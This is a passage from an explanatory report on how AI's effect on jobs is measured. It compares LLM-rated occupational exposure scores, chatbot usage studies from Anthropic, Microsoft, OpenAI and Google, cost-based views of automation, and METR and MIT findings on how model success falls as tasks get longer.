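In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the original rubric. Across these ratings and the GPT-4 ratings, the average share of a job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% as high risk. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives the example of economists,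 whose exposure was rated at 10% by GPT-4, just over 50% by GPT-5 and 80% by Claude.

Better AI can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 came out within months of each other, yet their exposure estimates for economists differ by almost 30 percentage points. The original rubric also describes a fixed, imaginary LLM with a limit of 2,000 words, so a rater that followed it literally would give the same labels today as in 2023, however much real models had improved. The newer models may have judged tasks by what current AI can do instead, or they may just rate more leniently, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

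Lund and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work. Short task descriptions also leave out a lot about these jobs. For example, assigning work to staff might take a supervisor five minutes with a spreadsheet or an afternoon of difficult conversations.

The choice of rater can change a conclusion about employment. When Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis of US counties with different models' scores, the estimated effect of AI exposure went from negative and statistically significant to positive and not significant. They recommend reporting results from several models.

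A different rubric may reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses one that first separates out physical tasks. Under it, three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, gave average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. But models that agree can still all be wrong, especially if they learned from similar texts about AI and jobs.

Desk work is also easy to tell apart from physical work. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the 2023 GPT-4 scores largely measure how much of an occupation is mental work, which isn't specific to AI. If Rai is right, the scores may still be a decent guide to which jobs involve thinking and writing, but they are a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

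### Updated ratings for 2026

Mouchel and colleagues wrote a new rubric that assumes an AI system can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated 18,796 O*NET tasks. In the main version, each model received passages from news and research about AI and facts about working conditions in the occupation. It also had to divide the task into steps and base its label on the part that takes most of the time.

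Six of the seven models labeled more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 ratings did (13.5%). But they labeled only 12% to 24% of tasks as needing added software or image capabilities, compared with 41.4% in 2023. Whether exposure has gone up or down therefore depends on how much weight those tasks get. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, with all seven models weighted equally.

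| Weight for tasks that need added software or image capabilities | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the weight reflects how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. A weight of 0 is the natural choice for someone who wants to know what AI can do now, while someone planning a five-year training program may reasonably prefer a higher one. With the usual weight of 0.5, the totals for 2023 and 2026 look similar, which hides how much the underlying ratings have changed.

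Without the added information and the instructions to break down the task, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5, instead of 39.0 million. Mouchel and colleagues removed all of these elements at once, so we don't know which one had the largest effect.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, also found less exposure when a language model had to think through the steps of a task. The model played a worker, listed the steps, and estimated how long each would take with and without a chatbot. For example, a restaurant host's task of taking reservations scored 80% to 100% automatable on an ordinary rubric. The step-by-step method gave a time saving of 0% to 25%, partly because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems is little help in calling people on the waiting list.

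Wan and colleagues estimated that in 46.6% of 857 occupations, AI could save at least 25% of the time on half or more of the tasks. With the ordinary rubric, the figure was 68.7%. Apart from the physical nature of some work, the main obstacles they identified were privacy and companies' proprietary systems, which are easy to overlook in a one-line task description. The lower figure seems more plausible for current chatbots, but it is still a model's estimate of how a hypothetical worker would spend the day.

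### Abilities, wages and workers' wishes

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an index based on human abilities rather than tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that they surveyed 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, about applications of AI such as translation. The respondents judged whether each application could be used for each of 52 abilities in O*NET, and the researchers then scored 774 occupations by the abilities they require. The average occupation scores 0, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average, so the scores are not shares of tasks.

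This method doesn't depend on how O*NET divides a job into tasks. But a translator and a waiter both need to understand speech, and AI that understands speech well affects their work very differently.

The International Labour Organization's 2025 index rates tasks for exposure to generative AI and groups occupations by level of exposure. Worldwide, about one in four workers is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. These figures count everyone in an exposed occupation, including people who may have no computer at work.

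The Iceberg Index, also from 2025, comes from a different MIT group than the worker-evaluation study. It compares the skills in each occupation with what existing AI tools can do and weights the overlap by wages. The result, 11.7% of the value of US wages, is lower than most exposure figures, but it measures dollars instead of tasks or workers. Neither this figure nor a share of tasks is the share of jobs that AI could replace.

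Unlike the other indices, WORKBank, a 2025 database from Stanford University, also covers which tasks workers want AI to take over. Its researchers asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about their own tasks, and asked AI experts which ones AI could handle. Workers wanted AI to take over about 46% of the tasks. Their wishes and the experts' judgments can differ in either direction. For example, a paralegal might gladly hand over the filing but want to keep interviewing clients, even if an AI system could ask the same questions.

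## Usage data: which tasks people bring to AI

A task can have a high exposure score even if nobody has ever used AI for it. Companies that run chatbots can check what people ask for because they have records of the conversations. Since early 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published studies that match their users' requests to tasks or activities in O*NET.

### How a conversation becomes a statistic

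The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, began with a paper by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They sampled one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai chatbot during one week in December 2024. Claude itself read and sorted the conversations to protect users' privacy.

A small Claude model first screened conversations for possible occupational tasks. Claude then matched each conversation that passed to one of about 19,500 O*NET task statements. The list was too long for Claude to process at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree. Claude picked one of 12 broad categories, then a narrower group, and finally a single task. The researchers counted the conversations for each task and dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. When several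 occupations listed the same task statement, the researchers split its conversations equally among them.

Suppose a florist asks Claude to write an apology to a couple whose wedding flowers arrived late and to calculate a 15% refund on $840. Claude could reasonably match this conversation to a florist's task, a customer service representative's task of dealing with complaints, or a bookkeeper's task of calculating what a customer is owed. If it chooses the complaint task, the conversation is counted under customer service representatives rather than florists, and the refund calculation isn't counted at all.

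Handa and colleagues got very similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation and when they counted user accounts instead of conversations, so the broad totals don't depend much on these choices. The figures for individual tasks are less certain. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, they judged that Claude had chosen an acceptable broad category 95% of the time, but an acceptable O*NET task only 86% of the time. They could read these conversations because users had submitted feedback on them, so the sample may not be typical.

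Even a low error rate can distort the figure for a rare task. If a task makes up 0.1% of conversations, and Claude wrongly assigns 0.2% of the other conversations to it, the task will look three times as common as it is.

### Telling work from leisure

After the screening, 23% of the conversations in the first Anthropic study were still unrelated to work. Handa and colleagues kept them because most resembled occupational tasks. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own diet counts as a dietitian's task. The method also ignores how difficult a request is, so a question about how to make a basic omelette can count as a cook's task.

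Later studies usually have an AI model label each message or conversation as work or non-work. The classifier instructions published in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. These labels are sensible guesses, but they would be wrong if the complaint was to a former employer or if a pharmacist was asking about pimples for a customer.

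The timing of conversations suggests that such labels are roughly right overall. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. The same data show a weakness of the earlier reports, which each drew on only seven days. Requests about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would greatly overstate how often people use AI for accounting.

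### The Anthropic index from 2025 to 2026

Coding has been the most common use in the index from the start. In the first report, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations, although only a few percent of US workers have such jobs. Arts and media came second with 10.3%. The table adds figures from Anthropic (2026), whose March report covers a week in February, and from a FAUN.dev timeline.

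| Date of the conversations | Share of the ten most common tasks | Share of computer and mathematical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 21% | 37% |
| March 2025 | – | 40% |
| August 2025 | 23% | – |
| November 2025 | 24% | – |
| February 2026 | 19% | 35% |

A dash means that these sources give no figure. All the figures are for Claude.ai.

Many programmers had moved from the chatbot to Claude Code, an agent that works directly on their files, so the fall from 24% to 19% doesn't mean that people had lost interest in using Claude for code. Claude Code's traffic appears in the data for Anthropic's API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task, so one job can count many times in the API data.

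Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, which leaves work at about 46% in both months. The average wage for the tasks people brought to Claude fell slightly, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, as new users asked more simple questions about topics like sports and the weather.

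Outside coding, AI use was spread thinly over many occupations. In the first report, AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for three-quarters or more in only 4%. For example, it was used for a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. In the March 2026 report, the share of occupations at or above the one-quarter mark was 49%, but that figure counts a task if it has appeared in any of the reports, so it can only go up.

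The threshold for "some use" is also very low, at fifteen conversations out of a million, so a task can count as one that people do with AI even if hardly anyone in the occupation uses AI for it.

### Delegating and collaborating

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. There are five patterns:

- Directive: the user hands over the task, for example by asking Claude to format a document.
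- Feedback loop: the user passes results back to Claude, such as the error message from a program, until it works.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine something together.
- Learning: the user wants an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work they have already done.

Anthropic calls the first two "automation" and the other three "augmentation". In the first report, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation. eWeek's *Anthropic’s AI Usage Study* (2025) reported that automation had become more common by September 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) put augmentation at just over half for November, and it rose slightly again in February. Software that uses the API is much more likely to delegate the whole task.

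The labels describe only what happens in the chat window, so someone who asks for a press release in one message and then spends an hour rewriting it outside the chat counts as automating the task. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and think the true share of augmentation may be higher.

The split also depends on the product. In the June 2026 data, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single message from the user. People who switch from chat to Claude Code may therefore delegate much more, even if they produce the same kind of writing.

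### Microsoft: the user's goal and the AI's action

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) recorded what users were trying to do separately from what the chatbot did. For example, if a café owner asks how to fix a jammed coffee grinder, the owner's goal is to repair equipment, but the chatbot only explains how. The study covered about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half came from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

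GPT-4o classified each conversation using O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which group the detailed work activities that people rated for *GPTs are GPTs*. It selected every activity that matched the user's goal, about three on average, and every activity that matched the AI's action, about six on average. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common. The most common user goals involved finding information and communicating, while the AI mostly explained, taught and advised.

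Matching activities is hard even for people. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and GPT-4o.

A language model also judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task, and how much of each work activity it had shown it could handle. The second measure, called scope, has six levels from "none" to "complete". Microsoft combined the measures into a score for each occupation:

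applicability = sum over activities of (covered × completion rate × scope share × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The scope share is the fraction of conversations with at least moderate scope, and the weight is the activity's importance in the occupation.

Suppose an occupation has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Copilot completes 80% of requests for the first and has at least moderate scope in 50% of them. For the second, the figures are 90% and 40%. The third falls below the 0.05% usage threshold, so it counts as zero. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.31. If ten times as many people asked about the first activity, the score would stay the same, so an occupation can't score highly just because its members use Copilot a lot. But the score depends heavily on the threshold. A score of 0.31 also doesn't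 mean that AI can do 31% of the job, and Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare occupations.

The completion labels are a weak substitute for the graders in GDPval or the MIT study. A conversation may end because the user is satisfied or because they have given up, and the two can look alike. When people judged completion in a different set of conversations, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25). Averages are more reliable than individual labels, and activities with high completion rates also tended to get more thumbs up.

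By these measures, Copilot was best at writing and explaining and worst at creating images and analyzing data. These results date from 2024, when models lacked the tools that today's agents use for data. Tomlinson and colleagues also found that use was becoming more varied. In the first month, 20 kinds of user goals covered three-quarters of activity. In the last month, 28 kinds covered the same share.

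### OpenAI: ChatGPT at home and in companies

OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to the HBS AI Institute, automated classifiers sorted the messages and no researcher read them. About 28% of the conversations involved help with writing.

The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 28% a year later. The number of work messages still rose if total traffic grew by more than about 70% over that year. The study left out ChatGPT's business and education subscriptions, where work use is presumably much more common. A later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found a work share of 18.5% in its Indian sample.

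OpenAI matched the work messages to broad O*NET activities and found much the same uses in nearly every occupation. According to Harvard Gazette (2025), educators used ChatGPT most for documenting and recording information, and salespeople used it most for making decisions and solving problems. David Deming, one of the researchers, concluded that people use ChatGPT in such a general way "that it applies to every job". The broad categories may explain part of this result, since almost any request for advice could count as solving a problem.

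The 2026 successor, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues), examines how companies use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations. The researchers could link 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations to employees' job titles, although many titles were missing. In the consumer studies, researchers have to guess users' jobs from what they ask.

More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing with ChatGPT in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. Legal questions and market research also came from many users but made up few of the messages. For example, if six of ten users in an office each ask one legal question and a programmer sends 94 messages about code, 60% of the users have asked a legal question, but only 6% of the messages are legal questions. The other usage studies mostly report shares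 of conversations or messages, so they can make an occasional but widespread use look unimportant.

Early-career workers sent ChatGPT about eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company, while executives sent fewer. But OpenAI doesn't know how many people in each role have no activity, so we can't calculate from these figures what share of junior staff or executives use it.

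### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic combined data on Claude usage with the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to measure "observed exposure". A task counts toward this measure if, by those ratings, AI could double its speed, with or without added software, and if enough people use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by its share of working time.

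The veterinary receptionist from the discussion of exposure scores spends half the day holding animals and 12.5% of it on each of four other tasks. AI could help with three of these: reminder letters, treatment summaries and scanned laboratory reports. Suppose Claude's users automate the letters, collaborate with it on the summaries and don't use it for the laboratory reports. Observed exposure is then 12.5% + 0.5 × 12.5% ≈ 19%, while the three tasks AI could help with take up 37.5% of the day.

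AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Another 30% of US workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards.

Only part of the gap between 94% and 33% is unused potential. Observed exposure gives collaboration half weight, so it would reach only 47% even if people collaborated with Claude on every feasible task. It also excludes use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Still, the finding that most feasible uses are rare is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

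Only 3% of Claude use was for tasks classed as out of reach in the 2023 ratings. This low share is weaker evidence for the ratings than it seems, because so much Claude use is coding, which was widely expected.

Google also found wide but shallow use. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) mapped about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models to O*NET in a study called ATLAS. TechInformed reports that use appeared in 68% of occupations, but in the median occupation with any use, only 21% of tasks reached Google's threshold. Axios' *Google* (2026) described this as "the average worker" using AI for 21% of tasks. That is a different claim, because people in the same occupation may use Gemini for different tasks, so a typical worker may use it for fewer than 21%, or for none. Axios also reported that less than 10% of interactions seemed aimed at automating non-routine mental work.

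### Why people use AI for some tasks and not others

Low use can be a sign of poor performance, because people stop using AI for tasks where it keeps failing, but it can also have many other causes. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that an LLM could speed up the task, but the company had never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic lists legal constraints, the need for specific software and the need for a person to verify the work as possible obstacles to such tasks.

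Some people also haven't learned what AI can do for them. In Anthropic's March 2026 data, conversations by people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as rated by Claude, than those by newer users. The difference was still about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. Practice is one explanation, but people who get good results are also more likely to keep using Claude, and those who left aren't in the data.

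High use doesn't prove high quality either, since people also use AI for drafts that they have to correct, like the paralegal's medical chronology. People may also have little reason to use AI for a task it usually does well. Suppose AI copies figures from delivery notes into a spreadsheet and gets 95% of the notes right. To find the errors in the other 5%, somebody has to compare every figure with the original, which may take as long as typing the figures in.

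How people use AI also differs from how they spend their time and what they think matters. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

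### Does cost decide what companies automate?

Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, and his colleague Damian Saccocio argue that companies will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not as soon as it is good enough. Their Fortune article, *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), begins with the group's earlier study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), which covered about 1,000 visual tasks in some 800 US occupations. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all the tasks studied.

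The main obstacle was the fixed cost of building a system. A factory that makes 70 million loaves a year may save money with a camera that detects spoiled ingredients. A corner bakery would pay about as much for the system but save very little labor.

LLMs need much less setup because companies can pay per use for a general model. But a company can't tell from a two-thirds success rate which results to trust, so Saccocio and Thompson include review and correction in the cost of AI.

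As in the GDPval calculation, the time spent on review can decide whether AI saves anything. Suppose a one-hour task costs $40 in wages. The model costs $1 per attempt, a worker needs 15 minutes ($10) to review the result, and one result in three is so bad that the worker starts again. The average cost is

1 + 10 + ⅓ × 40 ≈ $24.33,

so the company saves $15.67 per task. If the review takes 40 minutes instead, the average cost is $41 and AI loses money, although the model is exactly as good as before.

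Now suppose review takes 15 minutes, but connecting the model to the company's software and training the staff costs $20,000. The company needs to complete about 1,280 tasks to earn this back. That takes less than three weeks at 500 tasks a week, but about two and a half years at ten a week.

OpenAI's data on companies fit the argument about fixed costs. Among US public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for non-customers. Even within the same industry, companies with higher revenue were more likely to be customers. But large companies also have more technical staff and may be easier for OpenAI to sell to. Small ones may use cheaper subscriptions or another company's AI.

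Anthropic's account of its own workplace supports the point about review. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Few companies use AI this heavily, and Anthropic has an interest in describing its product as highly productive, although its admission that nobody can read all the output is unflattering.

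Cost is probably a better explanation of what companies automate than of what individuals do with a chatbot. An employee with a free account doesn't calculate the cost per task, and may use AI just because they dislike writing the first paragraph. A hospital may refuse to let AI handle patient records even if using AI would save money. Counting the legal risk as another cost makes the explanation hard to disprove, because every reason not to use AI then becomes a cost.

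### Each company sees only its own customers

Every company in these studies can observe only its own products, and none of them covers all of those.

| Study | Product | Period | Important use it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | Claude.ai, free and Pro | December 2024 – January 2025 | Business customers and the API |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Consumer Copilot, US only | January – September 2024 | Specialized AI tools and other companies' chatbots |
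| OpenAI's 2025 study | Consumer ChatGPT | May 2024 – June 2025 | Business and education subscriptions |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Enterprise | January 2024 – March 2026 | Personal accounts and the API |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Gemini app, AI Mode and API | April 6–19, 2026 | Google Workspace, enterprise platforms and agentic coding |

The differences are large enough to change the answer to what people mostly use AI for. Claude's users skew toward coding, and ChatGPT's toward writing. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* acknowledges that ATLAS leaves out Workspace, which includes the email and document software where many office workers would encounter Google's AI. Pooling all the companies' data would help, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a conversation and what counts as work.

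Outsiders also can't check the classifications, because the conversations are private. The companies publish some of the resulting data, and Microsoft has released its scores for every activity and occupation. But each company chooses which results to report and benefits if its products look useful. The finding that most people use AI for only a few tasks is more convincing because it does little to promote those products.

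Independent surveys can reach people who don't use AI and people who use several companies' products. Gallup asked 23,717 US employees in February 2026 how often they used AI at work. Half used it at least occasionally, and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Usage records could not have provided the first figure, because they don't include employees who don't use AI. Surveys can also cover why people don't use AI. Handa and colleagues cite a Danish survey from late 2023 in which half of the workers in exposed occupations had already used ChatGPT.

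Surveys also have errors, because people forget what they did or don't realize that a feature in their email program is AI, and few could say how many of their tasks involved a chatbot last month. Chatterji and colleagues therefore consider usage records more detailed, though they think surveys better capture who doesn't use AI and the obstacles to adopting it.

Anthropic has started to combine usage data with survey data by linking answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many managers seem to use Claude for other things, such as code, and would look like programmers in the usage data alone. The survey can't correct for who uses Claude, though. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs.

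## How success changes with task length, and how fast it is rising

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but not how large a task they can safely hand over. A model that writes a good ten-minute email may still fail at a two-day report. METR found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, while Mertens and colleagues at MIT found a gentle decline. The difference affects how suddenly AI might take over a worker's tasks.

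### Crashing waves and rising tides

The MIT team's "crashing waves" and "rising tides" differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply, so a model nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones. A better model moves the narrow range in between toward longer tasks. In a rising tide, success falls gradually, and a better model succeeds a little more often at tasks of every length.

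One logistic equation can describe both patterns. The July estimates for all 41 models together, with task length in minutes, are

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

For a ten-minute task, the base-10 logarithm of the length in minutes is 1 and the log-odds of success are 0.75, which is a success rate of 68%. The rate is 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only six or seven percentage points.

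Mertens and colleagues get a slope of −1.08 from METR's 2025 data, four times as steep. The table compares the two slopes by making both curves pass through 60% at 165 minutes, the median length in the July data. The right-hand column shows only the effect of the slope, not METR's result for any model.

| Task length | Slope of −0.27 (MIT) | Slope of −1.08 (METR's data) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 85% |
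| 100 minutes | 62% | 65% |
| 165 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 39% |

Suppose a new model can do tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could at the same success rate. The success rate on 165-minute tasks would then rise from 60% to 66% on the gentle curve, and from 60% to 82% on the steep curve.

In the MIT study, newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. According to the fitted equations, models from 2025 beat older ones by eight points on ten-minute tasks and nine points on 1,000-minute tasks. The advantage of large models over small ones shrank as tasks got longer, from ten points on ten-minute tasks to six points on 1,000-minute tasks.

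The slope also depends on the kind of work. In the July version, it was statistically significant in 11 of the 22 job families, where it ranged from −0.14 for office and administrative support to −0.39 for personal care and service. Length made no clear difference in the others, although some of those samples are small. The steepest slope in the April version was −0.93, so some of the early variation was probably noise.

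### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes three seconds. Another is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

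METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that one very slow person affects less than it would an ordinary mean. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

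Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025), doubling about every 207 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a new hire or freelancer would need for the task. Someone who already knows the project might be much faster. Agents are also usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

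### METR's newest results

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. The new set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. The best models soon reached the top of this range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

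METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

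Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress has been close to the fast end of that forecast.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, such as choosing the right file, while the MIT tasks usually take at least several minutes. Very short tasks could make METR's curve steeper because AI almost always succeeds at them. But when the MIT team removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

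The slope in METR's data varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that two-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A study with only tasks of two to 30 minutes would therefore find hardly any slope. But many of the MIT tasks take hours, where METR's curve is steep again.

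**Errors in reported length.** MIT's evaluators estimated how long a task would take, while METR timed people on most of its tasks. Random errors in length flatten the curve because some short tasks are counted as long and some long ones as short. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by adding increasingly large errors to data with a true slope of −1.08. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, at which a one-hour task might be recorded as 11 minutes or five and a half hours.

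They consider errors that large implausible, but the time people take on the same task can vary by that much. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix the same problems in METR's code. The contractors had to learn the code first, whereas the MIT assignments supply all the information, so completion times should vary less there. Errors in task length may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

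Random errors in the verdicts would also flatten the curve, because random scores don't depend on task length. But roughly three-quarters of the verdicts would have to be random to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. That is hard to reconcile with the clear difference the same evaluators found between older and newer models.

Combining different models didn't flatten the curve in the MIT data, though a combined curve can be flatter than the curve for each model. When the team allowed each model its own success rate and controlled for the evaluators' characteristics, the slope was −0.25. Few individual models had much steeper curves.

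Combining models in METR's data seems to understate the contrast with MIT. A rise from 50% to 80% success is 1.39 in log-odds. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, that rise happens over 0.70 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, which implies a slope of about −2 for a typical model. A curve with that slope through 60% at 165 minutes would give 95% at ten minutes and 24% at 1,000. METR's slope for individual models may therefore be about seven times as steep as MIT's, rather than four.

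**Clear-cut and open-ended tasks.** The most convincing explanation is that the two studies asked for different kinds of work. A program that must pass a test can fail because of one wrong line. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and every step matters, it succeeds on about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. Mertens and colleagues describe a theoretical model of this kind, in which success falls more steeply with task length when longer tasks involve longer chains of dependent steps.

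In the MIT study, the model's answer is at most 700 words long, even for an assignment that takes a person a week. The model therefore has only a few more chances to make a mistake than in a one-hour assignment, and a mistake may not matter. For example, a manager might still accept a leadership program with one weak workshop. If evaluators are also more lenient about long tasks, the curve of success against task length becomes even flatter.

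Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the MIT study's computer and mathematical tasks, which are closest to METR's, have a slope of only −0.29. It seems to matter more whether the AI has to produce something that works or write something that a person finds acceptable. Researchers could test this directly by having experienced programmers judge written answers to METR's tasks and comparing their verdicts with the results of running the code.

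Task length can also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Someone may need an hour to watch a video before answering an easy question about it.

### Success by length in conversations with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index report of January 2026 offers a comparison from actual use. Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate, for conversations from November 2025, how long each task would take a person without AI and whether the conversation had succeeded. In the API data, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours, and it dropped below 50% at about 3.5 hours. In the chatbot data, it dropped below 50% at about 19 hours.

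If typical tasks in those two API groups take half an hour and ten hours, the slope is about −0.5, which is between the MIT and METR figures but closer to MIT's.

The chatbot may do better on long tasks because people can divide the work into parts and correct mistakes along the way, which most software that uses the API doesn't do. But users also stop bringing long tasks that Claude keeps failing at, which makes the curve flatter than it would be for a random sample of tasks.

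The judge is also an AI, which can't see what happens after the chat. It may count a contract as a success even if a lawyer later finds a missing clause. Such hidden errors are probably more common in long tasks, so missing them could also make success appear to fall less steeply with task length than it really does.

### Two ways to measure the pace

To measure progress over time, Mertens and colleagues add the model's release date to the equation and use only frontier models. The July estimates are

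log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × years since January 2023

The log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year. At a success rate of 60%, this is a gain of about ten percentage points a year. Going from 60% to 80%, which halves the failure rate, raises the log-odds by 0.98 and so takes 0.98 ÷ 0.411 = 2.4 years. The team's own estimates of the time needed to halve the failure rate range from 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

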